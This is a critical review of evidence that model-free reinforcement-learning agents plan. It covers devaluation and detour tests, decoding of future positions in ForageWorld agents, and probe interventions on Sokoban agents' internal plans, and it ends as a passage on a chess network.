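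Next, the experimenter restores the original rewards and memories but swaps the ends of the corridors, so that L leads to Y and R leads to X. The experimenter then places each agent in the corridors, where it learns where they now lead. The successor learner corrects its expectations for L and R, but not for "left" and "right" at the start, because it has not made that choice again since the swap. It still expects left to lead to X, so it goes left. The planner combines the facts that left leads to L and L now leads to Y, so it goes right.

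| Agent | Values after X changes (left, right) | Choice | Values after the corridors swap (left, right) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached-value learner | 10, 4 | Left | 10, 4 | Left |
| Successor learner | 1, 4 | Right | 10, 4 | Left |
| Planner | 1, 4 | Right | 4, 10 | Right |

Right is the better choice after both changes. Only the swapped corridors distinguish the successor learner from the planner, so passing a devaluation test does not show that an agent plans. Passing a latent learning test does not show it either. A rat that wandered through a maze without food could learn which places follow which, and when it found food, that single reward would update the values of all the places that led there. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning along these lines. Detours are therefore the most demanding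 of the three classic tests.

The stored expectations also depend on the agent's habits, as *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* points out. If the agent has always turned left at a junction, it expects few visits to anything on the right, so a large new reward there will barely affect its choices. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that Momennejad and colleagues found that people also have such difficulties with changed transitions and policies.

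An agent could pass even the corridor test without looking ahead at the moment of choice. If it has time between the change and the test, it could replay its earlier trips in memory and correct its stored values, as Dyna does with simulated experience.

### Do ants and bees have maps?

Biologists have a parallel dispute about whether ants and bees combine their memories of familiar places into a map. A desert ant works out the straight line home by keeping a running total of the directions and distances it has walked, a process called path integration. If someone moves an ant from a feeder to another place, it walks the distance and direction that would have taken it home from the feeder, then searches in loops. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues put ants on stilts before their return journey, and the ants walked too far, evidently because they measure distance by their strides. Ants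 and bees also remember what familiar places look like and can steer by matching what they see to those memories.

In 1986 James Gould caught bees as they left the hive for a familiar feeding site and released them somewhere else. They flew directly towards the feeding site, and he concluded that they had a mental map. Fred Dyer ran a similar experiment in 1991, but released the bees at a low-lying site where they could not see the landmarks around their usual route. They did not take the short cut, so Gould's bees may simply have recognised a view.

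Researchers have continued to argue about whether bees navigate with a mental map. In 2014 James Cheeseman and colleagues used an anaesthetic to shift bees' internal clocks, which disrupts their ability to navigate by the sun. The bees still got home, and the researchers took this as proof of a map. Allen Cheung and colleagues replied that memories of views could explain the result. In 2011 Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner had already built a simulated insect that stored separate directions and distances and could take new short cuts without a map.

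An ant that knows of food 30 metres east of its nest and more food 40 metres north can walk directly from one site to the other without ever having made the trip. At the eastern site, it can subtract one stored vector from the other to find that the northern site is 30 metres west and 40 metres north, or 50 metres away in a straight line. ForageWorld's agents could return to remembered patches in the same way, especially since their auxiliary objective trains them to track their displacement from their starting point.

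The vector contains no information about what lies between the two sites. An ant that relied on it alone would walk up to a wall it had seen before and only then go round, whereas an animal with a map could immediately head for the end of the wall. A new short cut is therefore weaker evidence for a map than a detour that begins before the obstacle is in view.

### Tests for a model-free deep agent

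Researchers have already moved the reward while keeping the layout the same. *Learning to reinforcement learn* describes an experiment by Mirowski and colleagues in which the goal was in one of four alcoves of a fixed maze and moved between episodes. The agent took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time in an episode and about 30 on later trips. A network without memory did not improve in this way. The result resembles latent learning, since the agent already knew the layout and needed only to discover where the reward was. But the agent could have learned a route to each alcove during training and then remembered which one to use. Researchers have also run the two-step task, with the ambiguous results described above.

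A stricter test would change the transitions. Wang and colleagues kept them fixed, so their network never faced a reversal. Guez and colleagues tested Sokoban agents on new levels, with extra boxes and with thinking steps, but did not change what a push does. The ForageWorld studies did not include devaluation or planned detours.

ForageWorld would suit a detour test. Experimenters could let an agent see a long lake between two food patches early in an episode, then wait until it was hungry and on the far side. The lake would have to be too far away to see at the start of the trip. If the agent steered towards the end of the lake straight away, a stored direction to the food could not explain the detour. The experimenters would also need to rule out that the agent was repeating a route it had walked before.

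The two-step logic can also be adapted to foraging. In *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool (2026) had people collect treasure on three islands, where the rewards shrank with each harvest. Boats between the islands went to their usual destination 80% of the time and to the other island 20% of the time. People left earlier when they expected more treasure elsewhere, and this effect was stronger in those whose boat choices showed more planning. By contrast, Zalabak and colleagues treat the marginal value theorem's rule for leaving a patch as model-free, because an agent can follow it without planning, using only a running tally of past rewards.

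All of these tests are harder to interpret in a deep agent than in a rat. Researchers usually freeze the agent's weights, so it can respond to a change only through its observations and hidden state. An agent might fail because it never encountered changing corridors in training and cannot register the change, even if it plans well in other ways. It might also pass without planning if corridors changed constantly in training, because it could have learned a habit for each case.

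The best compromise is to train on many kinds of change and test on combinations the agent has not encountered. In a simpler choice task, Wang and colleagues left out some ranges of reward probabilities during training and found that the network still behaved similarly when tested on them. A test of planning could train the agent on mazes where either the rewards or the corridors change, then use new layouts where both change. Memorised responses would help little in the new mazes, although a sufficiently general rule might still succeed. The experiments on the two-step networks, the ForageWorld agents and Guez and colleagues' Sokoban agents did not include such a test.

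## Does decoding an agent's future position show that it plans?

In the April 2026 article, Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the decoding of future positions in ForageWorld "a strong indicator of planning". An agent that has already chosen a route should hold some information about where it leads, which an agent that decides each step as it comes needs less. The researchers find the result particularly striking because the agent had no training objective for planning or for building a world model.

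### The decoder

Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded the hidden state hₜ and the agent's true position at every step. For each time offset Δt, they fitted a separate decoder

f(hₜ) = A hₜ + b

where A is a 2-by-512 matrix of weights, with one column for each hidden unit, and b is a pair of constants, so the output is an x and a y coordinate. They chose A and b by ridge regression, which minimises

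L = Σ ‖Y(t + Δt) − f(hₜ)‖² + α‖A‖²

Here Y(t + Δt) is the agent's position Δt steps later, or earlier if Δt is negative. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which is needed because some units stay inactive for whole episodes, so the data barely constrain their weights.

The researchers trained the decoder on the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the last 25%. When Berg instead split the steps of a single episode at random, the decoder seemed to predict the agent's position 1,000 steps ahead, which is not believable. He explains that hidden states change smoothly over time, so almost every test step had a near-copy in the training set, and the decoder could infer the position from those neighbouring steps. Splitting by time and pooling many episodes largely removed this effect. The error then stayed below the chance baseline for positions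 within about 100 steps of the present, past or future, and levelled off at about 10 tiles for more distant steps.

The test steps still come from the same arenas as the training steps. Simmons-Edler and colleagues varied the number of arenas to check that the decoder did not depend on the features of any one arena, but holding out whole arenas would be a cleaner test.

The paper's chance baseline is the agent's average displacement, and Berg treats an error of that size as complete ignorance of position. The paper reports decoding better than this baseline "up to" 50 to 100 steps ahead. The April 2026 article describes the same result as high accuracy "at least" that far ahead, which is a much stronger claim.

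### Position relative to what?

The paper describes the decoder's target in two ways. The methods section describes it as the agent's displacement from the present, meaning how far and in which direction it will move from its current position. The results describe it as the agent's future position relative to the origin, the point where it started. Berg, whose agent has an LSTM instead of a GRU, resolves the ambiguity by testing both targets separately. The successful decoder predicted position relative to the origin.

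Suppose an agent is 30 tiles east of the origin and will be 38 tiles east in 50 steps. A decoder that reads only the present position and repeats it will output 30. Its error is 8 tiles, while guessing the origin would give an error of 38, so the decoder seems to predict the future well. But when the target is displacement, its output amounts to predicting no movement. That is the same as the baseline for displacement, which also has an error of 8 tiles, so the decoder does no better than the baseline.

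When Berg tried to decode displacement, the error followed the average-displacement line at nearly all offsets, dipping slightly for the previous 20 steps but not for future ones. Ridge regression is linear in its target, so with the same data and penalty, the displacement decoder equals the future-position decoder minus the present-position decoder. If that difference predicts nothing, the future-position decoder provides little information beyond the agent's present position.

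Simmons-Edler and colleagues also found that they could not decode position relative to the agent. They interpret this as a preference for one coordinate system over another, and suggest that it may help explain why agents keep returning to the origin. However, a plan to walk to a patch consists largely of information about the patch's position relative to the agent, so this failure is evidence against their main conclusion.

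Failure to decode an agent's future position doesn't rule out a plan. The network computes every action from the hidden state being decoded, so that state must contain some information about the next step. A decoder that finds no trace of upcoming movement is therefore probably not sensitive enough to detect a short plan. The state could also encode a route in a form that a linear decoder cannot read.

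### Persistence

An agent that moves at most one tile per step cannot be far away a few steps later. Its future position is therefore partly predictable from its present one, whether or not it plans. Let σ be the typical spread of the agent's position along one axis and ρ the correlation between its positions now and Δt steps later. If the spread stays the same over time, the best linear prediction from the present position alone has an error of

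σ √(1 − ρ²)

which is below σ whenever ρ is not zero. With ρ = 0.9, the error is 0.44σ, and with ρ = 0.5 it is still only 0.87σ. A decoder with access to the present position will beat a guess at the average position for as long as any correlation remains. The correlation is also the same forwards and backwards in time, so persistence would make past and future decodable over similar ranges, as they are in ForageWorld.

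An agent's future position is even easier to predict when it has regular habits. Imagine an agent that shuttles between two patches, one at x = 0 and the other at x = 20, at one tile per step. Its only rule is to walk until it reaches a patch and then turn round. If it is at x = 6 and heading east, it will be at x = 16 in ten steps. If it is at x = 14 and heading east, it will reach the patch in six steps, turn, and also be at x = 16 in ten. Its current position and heading determine exactly where it will be ten steps later.

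Even a linear decoder predicts this agent's future position well, although the agent never computes where it will be. Ten steps ahead, the best linear prediction is position 15 if the agent is heading east and 5 if it is heading west. The typical error is 2.9 tiles, compared with 5.8 for always guessing the midpoint. An agent now at x will always be at 20 − x twenty steps later, so at that distance the linear decoder makes no error. Because the whole cycle takes 40 steps, the same formula is also exact 100 steps ahead.

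Real ForageWorld agents are less regular, but they do walk fairly directly between patches and return to the same ones. The study lacks a control decoder that receives only the agent's present position, heading and observation. The control needs the observation because it includes the agent's food and water levels and any cow within view, which all help to predict where the agent will go. If adding the hidden state to these inputs substantially reduced the error in unseen arenas, the hidden state would contain information about the future that the present situation does not provide. Berg's displacement test comes closest to this comparison, and its result is discouraging.

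An agent that only stores the direction of the last good patch could produce even a clear improvement, because the decoder would detect that direction.

### What happened without the position objective

The standard agent had an auxiliary objective of estimating its current position through a small output layer attached to the hidden state. The extra loss was the squared distance between the estimated and true positions, with a weight of 0.025. Simmons-Edler and colleagues chose that weight from several candidates to balance performance against the quality of the position encoding. They therefore trained the network to represent the agent's current position in the same coordinates that the decoder later recovered. Because position changes gradually, this representation also contains some information about where the agent will be in the near future.

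When they removed the objective, decoding accuracy fell to chance for both past and future positions. Berg likewise found that an agent without it did not learn an accurate representation of position. Badman and colleagues described the difference more mildly, saying that agents trained with the objective had "clearer" representations of past and future locations.

The April 2026 article is right that the agent had no objective for planning, but the agent did have an objective for position, and the decoding depended on that objective. The decoded information therefore did not emerge from reward alone. This weakens the paper's claim that planning-like behaviour arose "purely through emergent dynamics", at least with respect to the neural evidence.

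The paper reports that agents in the ablation whose position cannot be decoded still move in much the same way. If so, that behaviour does not require decodable position information, and the exploratory loops and direct returns need another explanation, at least in those agents.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute the ablated agent's lower performance in large arenas to its inability to encode its position, which is plausible because small errors of direction matter more over long distances. But the ablated agent was trained from scratch without the auxiliary objective, so the ablation can't separate two possible explanations. Knowing its position might help a trained agent choose where to go, or the extra training signal might have helped the network learn a better memory in general. The ablation also can't rule out that the ablated agent tracks its position in a nonlinear form.

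The pruning results also make the planning interpretation harder to support. Pruned networks gave moderately better decoding than unpruned ones, with about the same reward. If decoding accuracy measured planning, pruning would have made the agents better planners with no visible benefit. It seems more likely that pruning made the position information easier to decode by concentrating it in fewer units. Berg's results fit this explanation, since a decoder that used only the 50 most influential units in a pruned network did almost as well as one that used all 512, while one that used the 50 least influential units performed at chance. He calls this a lesion analysis, but he removed the units only from the decoder's input, not from the agent, so it does not show that the agent's behaviour depends on them.

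Simmons-Edler and colleagues also compared the weights of the past and future decoders. The two decoders used overlapping groups of units, but the overlap shrank at longer offsets, more clearly in pruned networks. Separate units for the future would be interesting because persistence gives no reason to expect them. But the decodable signal is weak at long offsets, so the fitted weights contain more noise, which could reduce the overlap on its own. Berg found the opposite effect of pruning in his LSTM agents, where past and future overlapped more in the pruned network than in the unpruned one.

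### Blind agents that remember the past better than the future

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) ran a similar analysis with a more demanding target in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. Their agents had to reach a given point in a simulated house without vision, so they could discover walls only by bumping into them. The agents used an LSTM for memory and were trained with a version of PPO and no auxiliary objectives. They reached the goal in 95% of episodes in houses they had never visited.

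The blind agents received their exact position and heading relative to the start at every step, along with the location of the goal. They only had to store this information, so they can't show that an agent learns to track its position from reward alone. A ForageWorld agent, by contrast, has to work out its position from its own movements and what it sees.

The agent received its present position as an input, so decoding its position relative to the start would have been almost trivial over short periods. Wijmans and colleagues instead decoded its displacement from its present position. They tested the decoder in unseen houses and used as a chance baseline a decoder given the hidden state from a different journey. The error for the agent's location 100 steps earlier was 55% of the true displacement, or 1.0 metre, compared with 100%, or 3.2 metres, for the baseline. The decoder still did better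 than chance for the location ten steps ahead, but further into the future it was no better than the baseline in absolute error and worse in relative error.

With persistence removed, past and future are no longer symmetric. The agents kept a long record of where they had been but carried little readable information about where they were going, even though they knew their goal. Wijmans and colleagues explain that the largest errors came when the agent had to backtrack. An agent that knew a path would fail would not have taken it, so its hidden state could not predict the retreat. A planner that cannot see walls will often end up somewhere it did not intend, so poor long-range decoding is weak evidence against planning.

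The study also tested whether the contents of memory are useful for navigation. After one agent had finished its journey, the researchers copied its final memory into a second agent and sent that agent from the same start to the same goal. They measured path efficiency on a scale where 100% means that the agent always reaches the goal by the shortest route. The first agent scored 62.9% and the second 85.0%, mainly because the second cut out the first's detours. One control group started with an empty memory, and another with the memory of an untrained network moved along the same path. Both scored about 13 points lower than the second agent.

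The second agent was trained with such transplants, so the experiment shows that the memory contains usable spatial information, but not that the first agent used it in the same way. Better evidence about the first agent comes from limiting its memory. When it could access only the current step, it almost never reached the goal, and its performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

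An untrained network is a useful control for decoding too, because even random recurrent weights preserve traces of past inputs. When Wijmans and colleagues decoded floor maps from agents that could see, the untrained network scored higher than the trained one on one measure of accuracy (42.9% against 40.1%) and lower on another (53.1% against 61.8%). In ForageWorld, decoding fell to chance without the position objective, so such traces probably don't explain the original result.

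### Predicting planners and non-planners

A direct way to test whether we can infer planning from prediction is to compare agents that plan with agents that do not. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) did this with four agents in Sokoban in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan with a learned model. Chung et al. class the third, the DRC, as an implicit planner and the fourth, a feedforward agent trained with IMPALA, as a non-planner.

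For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. They also trained a baseline predictor that saw only the current board and action, a kind of control that the ForageWorld study lacks.

The predictor was right about MuZero 40% of the time with the baseline inputs, and 87% of the time when it also received the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most. Thinker's plans gave a similar improvement. An explicit plan therefore adds a lot of information beyond the present situation, even though MuZero searches again at every step and can change its plan.

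Using internal activations improved prediction only moderately for both the DRC and the IMPALA agent. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations might contain plans, or might represent the current board in a form that is easier for the predictor to learn from than the raw image, but they don't decide between the two. The second explanation also applies to ForageWorld, and the IMPALA result makes it hard to dismiss, because activations helped to predict an agent that supposedly had no plan.

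However, the label "non-planner" is an assumption. Chung and colleagues chose it because the agent has no world model or planning algorithm and does not behave like a planner, but a deep feedforward network might still do some lookahead within its layers. Five actions is also a much shorter horizon than 50 steps.

They also used their predictors to forecast whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen tile, painted blue, within five steps. Activations from the DRC and the IMPALA agent did not improve these forecasts at all. The tile had no effect on reward, so the networks may have ignored it, and the failure gives little evidence about whether the agents plan.

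Chung and colleagues also tested a different method. They trained a separate model of Sokoban, ran each agent inside it for five steps and gave the result to the predictor. When the model was accurate, this method predicted the DRC and IMPALA agents better than the explicit planners could be predicted from their own plans. Neither the DRC nor the IMPALA agent used the model to choose its moves. An observer who knows the rules and the policy can predict an agent that never looks ahead, so predictability is a poor sign of planning. Evidence of planning has to show that the agent itself represents the prediction and acts on it.

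### An experiment for ForageWorld

A stricter version of the detour test, in which a lake lies between the agent and its food, would use two copies of the arena that differ only in whether a gap in the middle of the lake is open or closed. Early in the episode, the experimenters would force the agent through the same moves in both copies, past the food patch and the gap and then far away. They would release it when it was hungry and the lake was out of view.

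At that moment the agent's position, heading, observation and bodily needs are the same in both copies, so persistence cannot produce any difference between them. If a decoder trained in other arenas predicts a path through the gap in one copy and around the end of the lake in the other, the difference must come from the agent's memory of the gap. The agent's actual routes in the two copies should also diverge before the lake comes into view.

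The researchers would then change the decoded future and leave the decoded present alone, much as others have intervened on Sokoban agents. Let A₀ be the weights of the decoder for the present position and A₃₀ the weights for the position 30 steps ahead. They would look for the smallest change δ to the hidden state such that

A₀ δ = (0, 0) and A₃₀ δ = (20, 0)

which moves the decoded future position 20 tiles east without moving the decoded present one. This gives four equations in 512 unknowns, so there are normally many solutions. If the future decoder only rescales the present position, there are none, because any change that leaves one reading alone also leaves the other alone. The size of δ could match the difference between the two predicted routes, and random changes of equal size would serve as a control.

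If the agent with the open gap then sets off around the lake, and random changes have no such effect, the decoded route guides its actions. If the two copies take different routes but δ has no effect, the agent uses its memory of the gap and the decoder is reading a by-product. The test lakes should be new to the agent, to guard against learned habits. Running the experiment on agents trained with and without the position objective would also show whether reward alone can produce the ability.

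## Do the plans found inside Sokoban agents control what they do?

Researchers have already run experiments in Sokoban like the one suggested for ForageWorld, in which they would change a decoded future and see whether the agent follows the new one. Bush and colleagues decoded plans from a DRC agent's memory, rewrote parts of them and watched where the agent went. At about the same time, Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar experiments on much harder levels and found weaker effects.

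### Conditions on the inside

Guez and colleagues define planning by behaviour, while Bush and colleagues define it by what happens inside the agent. Bush and colleagues take a plan to be a sequence of possible future actions. In their definition, an agent plans only if it forms such plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. The agent does not need an explicit world model to make these predictions.

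This is stricter than the behavioural definition. The latent-state learner in the two-step task, for example, adapts quickly but never represents a course of action. An agent could also contain a readable plan and still fail the test because its actions depend on something else. Forming, evaluating and following a plan therefore need separate evidence.

### Arrows on the board

Researchers have to guess what form a plan takes before they can look for it. The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, and in Sokoban what happens on a square depends on its neighbours, so Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square. They defined two quantities for every square. The agent direction is the side from which the agent will next enter the square, and the box direction is the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each can be up, down, left or right, or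 "never" if no such move will happen.

Suppose the agent is about to push a box two squares right onto a target and leave it there. The box's current square and the square to its right both have the box direction "right", and the target has "never". After the first push, the square the box left also changes to "never", unless another box will pass through it later. These values are not known until the episode is over, so a probe that reads them in advance is reading a forecast of the agent's own behaviour.

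The agent had trained for 250 million steps and solved 97.3% of unseen levels from the unfiltered set. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. The correct answer for most squares is usually "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore computed an F1 score for each of the five answers and averaged them, so that each of the rare directions counts as much as "never".

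They compared each probe with a baseline probe that saw the raw observation of the same square. The scores below are for the best layer.

| Quantity | Network, one square | Observation, one square | Network, 3-by-3 patch | Observation, 3-by-3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent direction | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box direction | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

A wider view improves the baseline a lot and the network probe very little, so the network seems to store the information about a square at that square. The baseline is fairly weak because it uses at most nine squares here, while the network's activations already draw on the whole board. A more sophisticated program given the full board could predict more. Still, the comparison shows that the network has computed something that is not visible locally, which the ForageWorld study could not show because it had no such control.

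Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent instead stores a list of moves such as "left, left, up". They trained probes on a layer's entire state to predict the action from one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 parameters, 64 times as many as the small probes, but beat their baseline by only a small margin. The plan shows where each box will go but leaves the order of the pushes unclear, so it doesn't fit well with a definition of plans as sequences of actions. It fits better with the definition used by Taufeeque and colleagues, who say a network represents a plan if a simple model can use the current hidden state and a future board position to predict the action the agent will take there. They call the plan causally represented if changing the hidden state also changes those actions to match.

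### Plans that improve before the first move

To see whether plans develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five thinking steps at the start of each of 1,000 episodes. The network passes through its layers three times per step, so the wait gave it 15 extra passes, or ticks. After each tick they decoded the arrows and compared them with what the agent went on to do. The match improved over the 15 ticks for both agent and box directions, in all three layers, although the agent saw nothing new.

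They treat this score as the quality of the plan, but it measures how well the plan agrees with later behaviour. A bad plan would score well if the agent followed it faithfully. A network that gradually settled on a decision by any method would also produce a rising curve.

Specially built levels are more informative. In each, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, so the agent has to push that box aside first. Bush and colleagues varied the length of the corridor and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels. It needed none for corridors of 2 squares, one for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14.

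Applying a rule of thumb such as "don't block corridors" would take no longer in a longer corridor, but a computation that has to travel from the far end to the entrance would. The decoded plans are consistent with this kind of computation. In corridors of 14 squares, the agent's planned path grew back from the far box towards the entrance. When the path reached the entrance, the plan changed from pushing the first box onto the target to pushing it aside.

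This is also some of the better evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues describe other levels in which the early plan sends two boxes to the same target, and a few ticks later the plan sends one of them elsewhere. In other levels they added a wall across a planned route, and the agent planned a detour. When they removed a wall to open a short cut, the agent changed its plan in three of the five published examples and kept to the long route in the other two.

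The examples look persuasive, but they are selected cases in levels made for the purpose. They show that unworkable plans tend to disappear, but not that a prediction of failure is the cause. The network might simply reinforce arrows that connect to one another while the rest fade. Of the conditions that Bush and colleagues set, evaluation has the least support.

### Rewriting the plan

The interventions test whether the agent follows the arrows. For each answer k, such as "right" or "never", a probe has learned a list of 32 weights, wₖ. The probe gives that answer when a square's activations g point strongly along wₖ, so the researchers pushed them that way by simple addition:

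g′ = g + wₖ

They built 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push one remaining box along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to produce 200 levels of each type. Without interference, the agent took the short route. To try to make it take the long route, they added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a directional arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it.

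An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so merely disrupting the agent or getting it stuck counted as a failure. As a control, the researchers added random vectors of about the same size.

| Layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
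| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well at diverting the agent from its path, but their results varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Some must have worked in most levels and others in hardly any. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along a short path can divert the agent. The probe vectors were far more successful and consistent. The contrast is clearest for box routes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

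Bush and colleagues then left out the "never" vectors and kept only the arrow at the start of the long route. Success fell in both types of level, but much more in those that tested the agent's path. They infer that the agent chooses its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", and relies more on the arrows when it routes boxes.

All of these interventions make the agent play worse, but many other changes to a network would do the same. An experiment in the appendix is more convincing because it improves the agent's play. It uses 200 levels with the same corridor trap. The agent solves none of them unaided but solves most when given thinking steps. The researchers added a single arrow at the corridor's mouth, as if the agent already planned to walk in. Adding the arrow in the second layer was highly successful, and the agent pushed the obstructing box aside and finished levels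 it would otherwise have failed.

The edit targeted only the agent's path, but it changed where the box went. Something in the network must have connected the two, which is hard to explain if the arrows are by-products with no effect on behaviour. The result is also closer to causal evidence of evaluation than the pictures are, because the network abandoned the planned push when it conflicted with the planned path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects such conflicts in or just after the second layer. Editing the box's arrow in that layer worked no better than using random vectors, but in the third layer it worked much better than editing the agent's arrow.

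### Plans and the benefit of thinking appear together

If the agent uses thinking steps to improve its arrows, it should start to benefit from thinking at about the point in training when the arrows appear. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes for each copy, since a less experienced agent behaves differently and so has different arrows. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved with five thinking steps than with none.

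The two measures were strongly correlated. Copies with poorly formed arrows gained little from the thinking steps, and the gains became reliable only once the arrows were well developed. Copies whose plans improved during those steps also tended to solve more levels.

This fits the planning account, but it would be weak evidence without the interventions. Nearly every ability improves in the first 50 million steps, so many pairs of measurements would rise together. An agent also becomes easier to predict as its behaviour becomes more consistent, which would raise the probe scores even if the agent did not use the arrows to plan.

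### A harder test

Taufeeque and colleagues objected that most hand-built levels do not require long-term planning. They trained a DRC of the same size for 2 billion steps, eight times as long, and tested it on the standard hard levels, which greedy play cannot solve. They ignored the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming.

Their box probe predicted at least 90% of the box moves that the agent made, 50 steps before they happened. The probe's F1 score, which also penalises predicted moves that never happened, was 86.4%, compared with 72.3% for predictions of the agent's own directions. Persistence could explain much of the decoding at a similar range in ForageWorld, but it explains little here because a box that the agent has not yet touched is not moving. The level's layout does help the probe, because walls often leave a box only one useful way out.

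For their interventions, they looked for the smallest change that would raise a probe's reading to a chosen level α. If h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights, the new activations are

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

Suppose there are only two activations, h = (1, 1), with weights p = (3, 4) and α = 30. The reading h·p is 7, so it must rise by 23 to reach α. Since ‖p‖² = 25, the method adds 23/25 of p, or (2.76, 3.68), to the activations, which makes the new reading exactly 30. If the reading had already been above 30, the activations would have stayed the same. Bush and colleagues' method adds the same amount in either case. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the readings for the other directions to zero, and report that they needed this more precise method to see any effects on hard levels.

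They then edited the square where a box or the agent currently stood and checked whether that box or agent moved in the new direction. They did the same with probes for which box the agent would push next and which target it would fill next.

| Probe | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 4.6% | 13.2% |

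Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent seemed to ignore edits that would trap a box against a wall. For the "best case" column, they therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious deadlock.

Allowing three attempts would raise the success rate even if deadlocks played no part. If each attempt worked independently with probability 0.493, at least one would work in 1 − 0.507³ ≈ 87% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% observed. For agent directions, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.929³ ≈ 20%, almost exactly the observed figure. The best-case numbers are therefore little evidence that deadlocks caused the failures, and 49.3% is the better summary of how well the box edits worked. Comparing success rates for harmful and harmless pushes would test the deadlock explanation directly.

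A planner wouldn't necessarily score 100%, because an agent that evaluates its plans should reject some bad instructions. Obeying every edit would suggest that the agent follows plans without evaluating them. But researchers can't count both successes as evidence that plans guide the agent and failures as evidence that it evaluates them, unless they say beforehand which edits should fail.

The edits also changed only one square, leaving arrows for the original route in the surrounding squares. Taufeeque and colleagues think this contradiction may have made the network malfunction. In a nearly empty room, the agent followed the edited arrows for four steps, then abandoned the imposed route for a shorter plan of its own when the edits stopped. So 49% may understate how closely the agent follows a coherent box plan. Edits of similar or greater strength using the next-box and next-target probes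 gave weak results, so it is unlikely that just any large disturbance would have worked as well.

### Why the studies disagree about the agent's own path

The studies agree fairly well about boxes but not about the agent's path, for which Bush and colleagues report success rates of 90% to 99% and Taufeeque and colleagues report 7%.

Differences between the levels probably explain much of the gap. In the hand-built levels, both paths lead to the same group of boxes, so the agent's choice of path doesn't affect the boxes. In a hard level, the agent's next step usually depends on which box it is about to push and from which side, so an arrow that sends it elsewhere conflicts with the box plan. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same contrast in their own toy levels. Editing the agent's directions reliably made it take the chosen path when two were equally good, but editing the box directions steered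 it better when many paths would work. They conclude that the agent prioritizes box directions and uses its own directions as secondary guidance. Bush and colleagues reached a similar view after inspecting decoded plans and finding that most mistakes were in the agent's movements between pushes.

The edits were also very different. Bush and colleagues marked the whole short path as "never", step after step, and found that success depended heavily on those marks. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the agent's current square, leaving out the marks along the path that had mattered most. Their measure was also stricter, because they checked whether each edit produced the requested move. In the hand-built levels, Bush and colleagues kept applying their edits and counted only the final route.

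The probes may even measure slightly different things. Bush and colleagues record the side from which the agent enters a square, while Taufeeque and colleagues record the direction in which it leaves. When Bush and colleagues tried the leaving direction, single-square probes decoded it somewhat less well than the entering side, so it may be a poorer match for what the network stores.

Marking whole paths as "never" on the hard levels would show how much of the gap is due to the method. Until then, the most plausible reading is that the box plan has real control over what the agent does, while the planned path matters mainly when several paths would work equally well for moving the boxes.

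### Other networks and Mini PacMan

The DRC's design is unusually well suited to this kind of plan. Bush and colleagues found similar arrows in two other sizes of DRC, one with a single layer that runs nine times per move and one with nine layers that each run once. In the nine-layer version, the arrows were clear only in the later layers.

Their results for a ResNet, a feedforward network without memory, are more surprising. Box directions became easier to decode up to about the tenth of its 24 blocks, and agent directions up to about the sixteenth, as if the network computed the boxes' paths before the agent's. Interventions could also change the agent's route, though they needed vectors four times as strong and worked very well in the first block, where the probes were less accurate. In a different ResNet, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Its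 plans did not improve during the episode, because a network without memory has to compute them again for every move.

This weakens the critic's argument from the high scores of feedforward networks. If such a network builds a plan during a single pass through its layers, its score is not evidence that the levels can be solved without planning. This also adds to the doubt about whether Chung and colleagues were right to class a feedforward agent as a non-planner.

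The evidence from a second game, Mini PacMan, is much weaker. In this game, an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on it and found little sign of the agent directions they had used in Sokoban. After some experimentation, they could decode which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps, but a search through several concepts is likely to turn up one that a probe can read. The decoded squares do form connected paths, often towards a pill or an edible ghost. However, Bush and colleagues did not intervene on these representations, so they are open to the same objections as the decoded positions in ForageWorld.

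### Look-ahead in a chess network

The strongest evidence from outside Sokoban concerns Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that normally combines a neural network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network with the search switched off. The network has 109 million parameters and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

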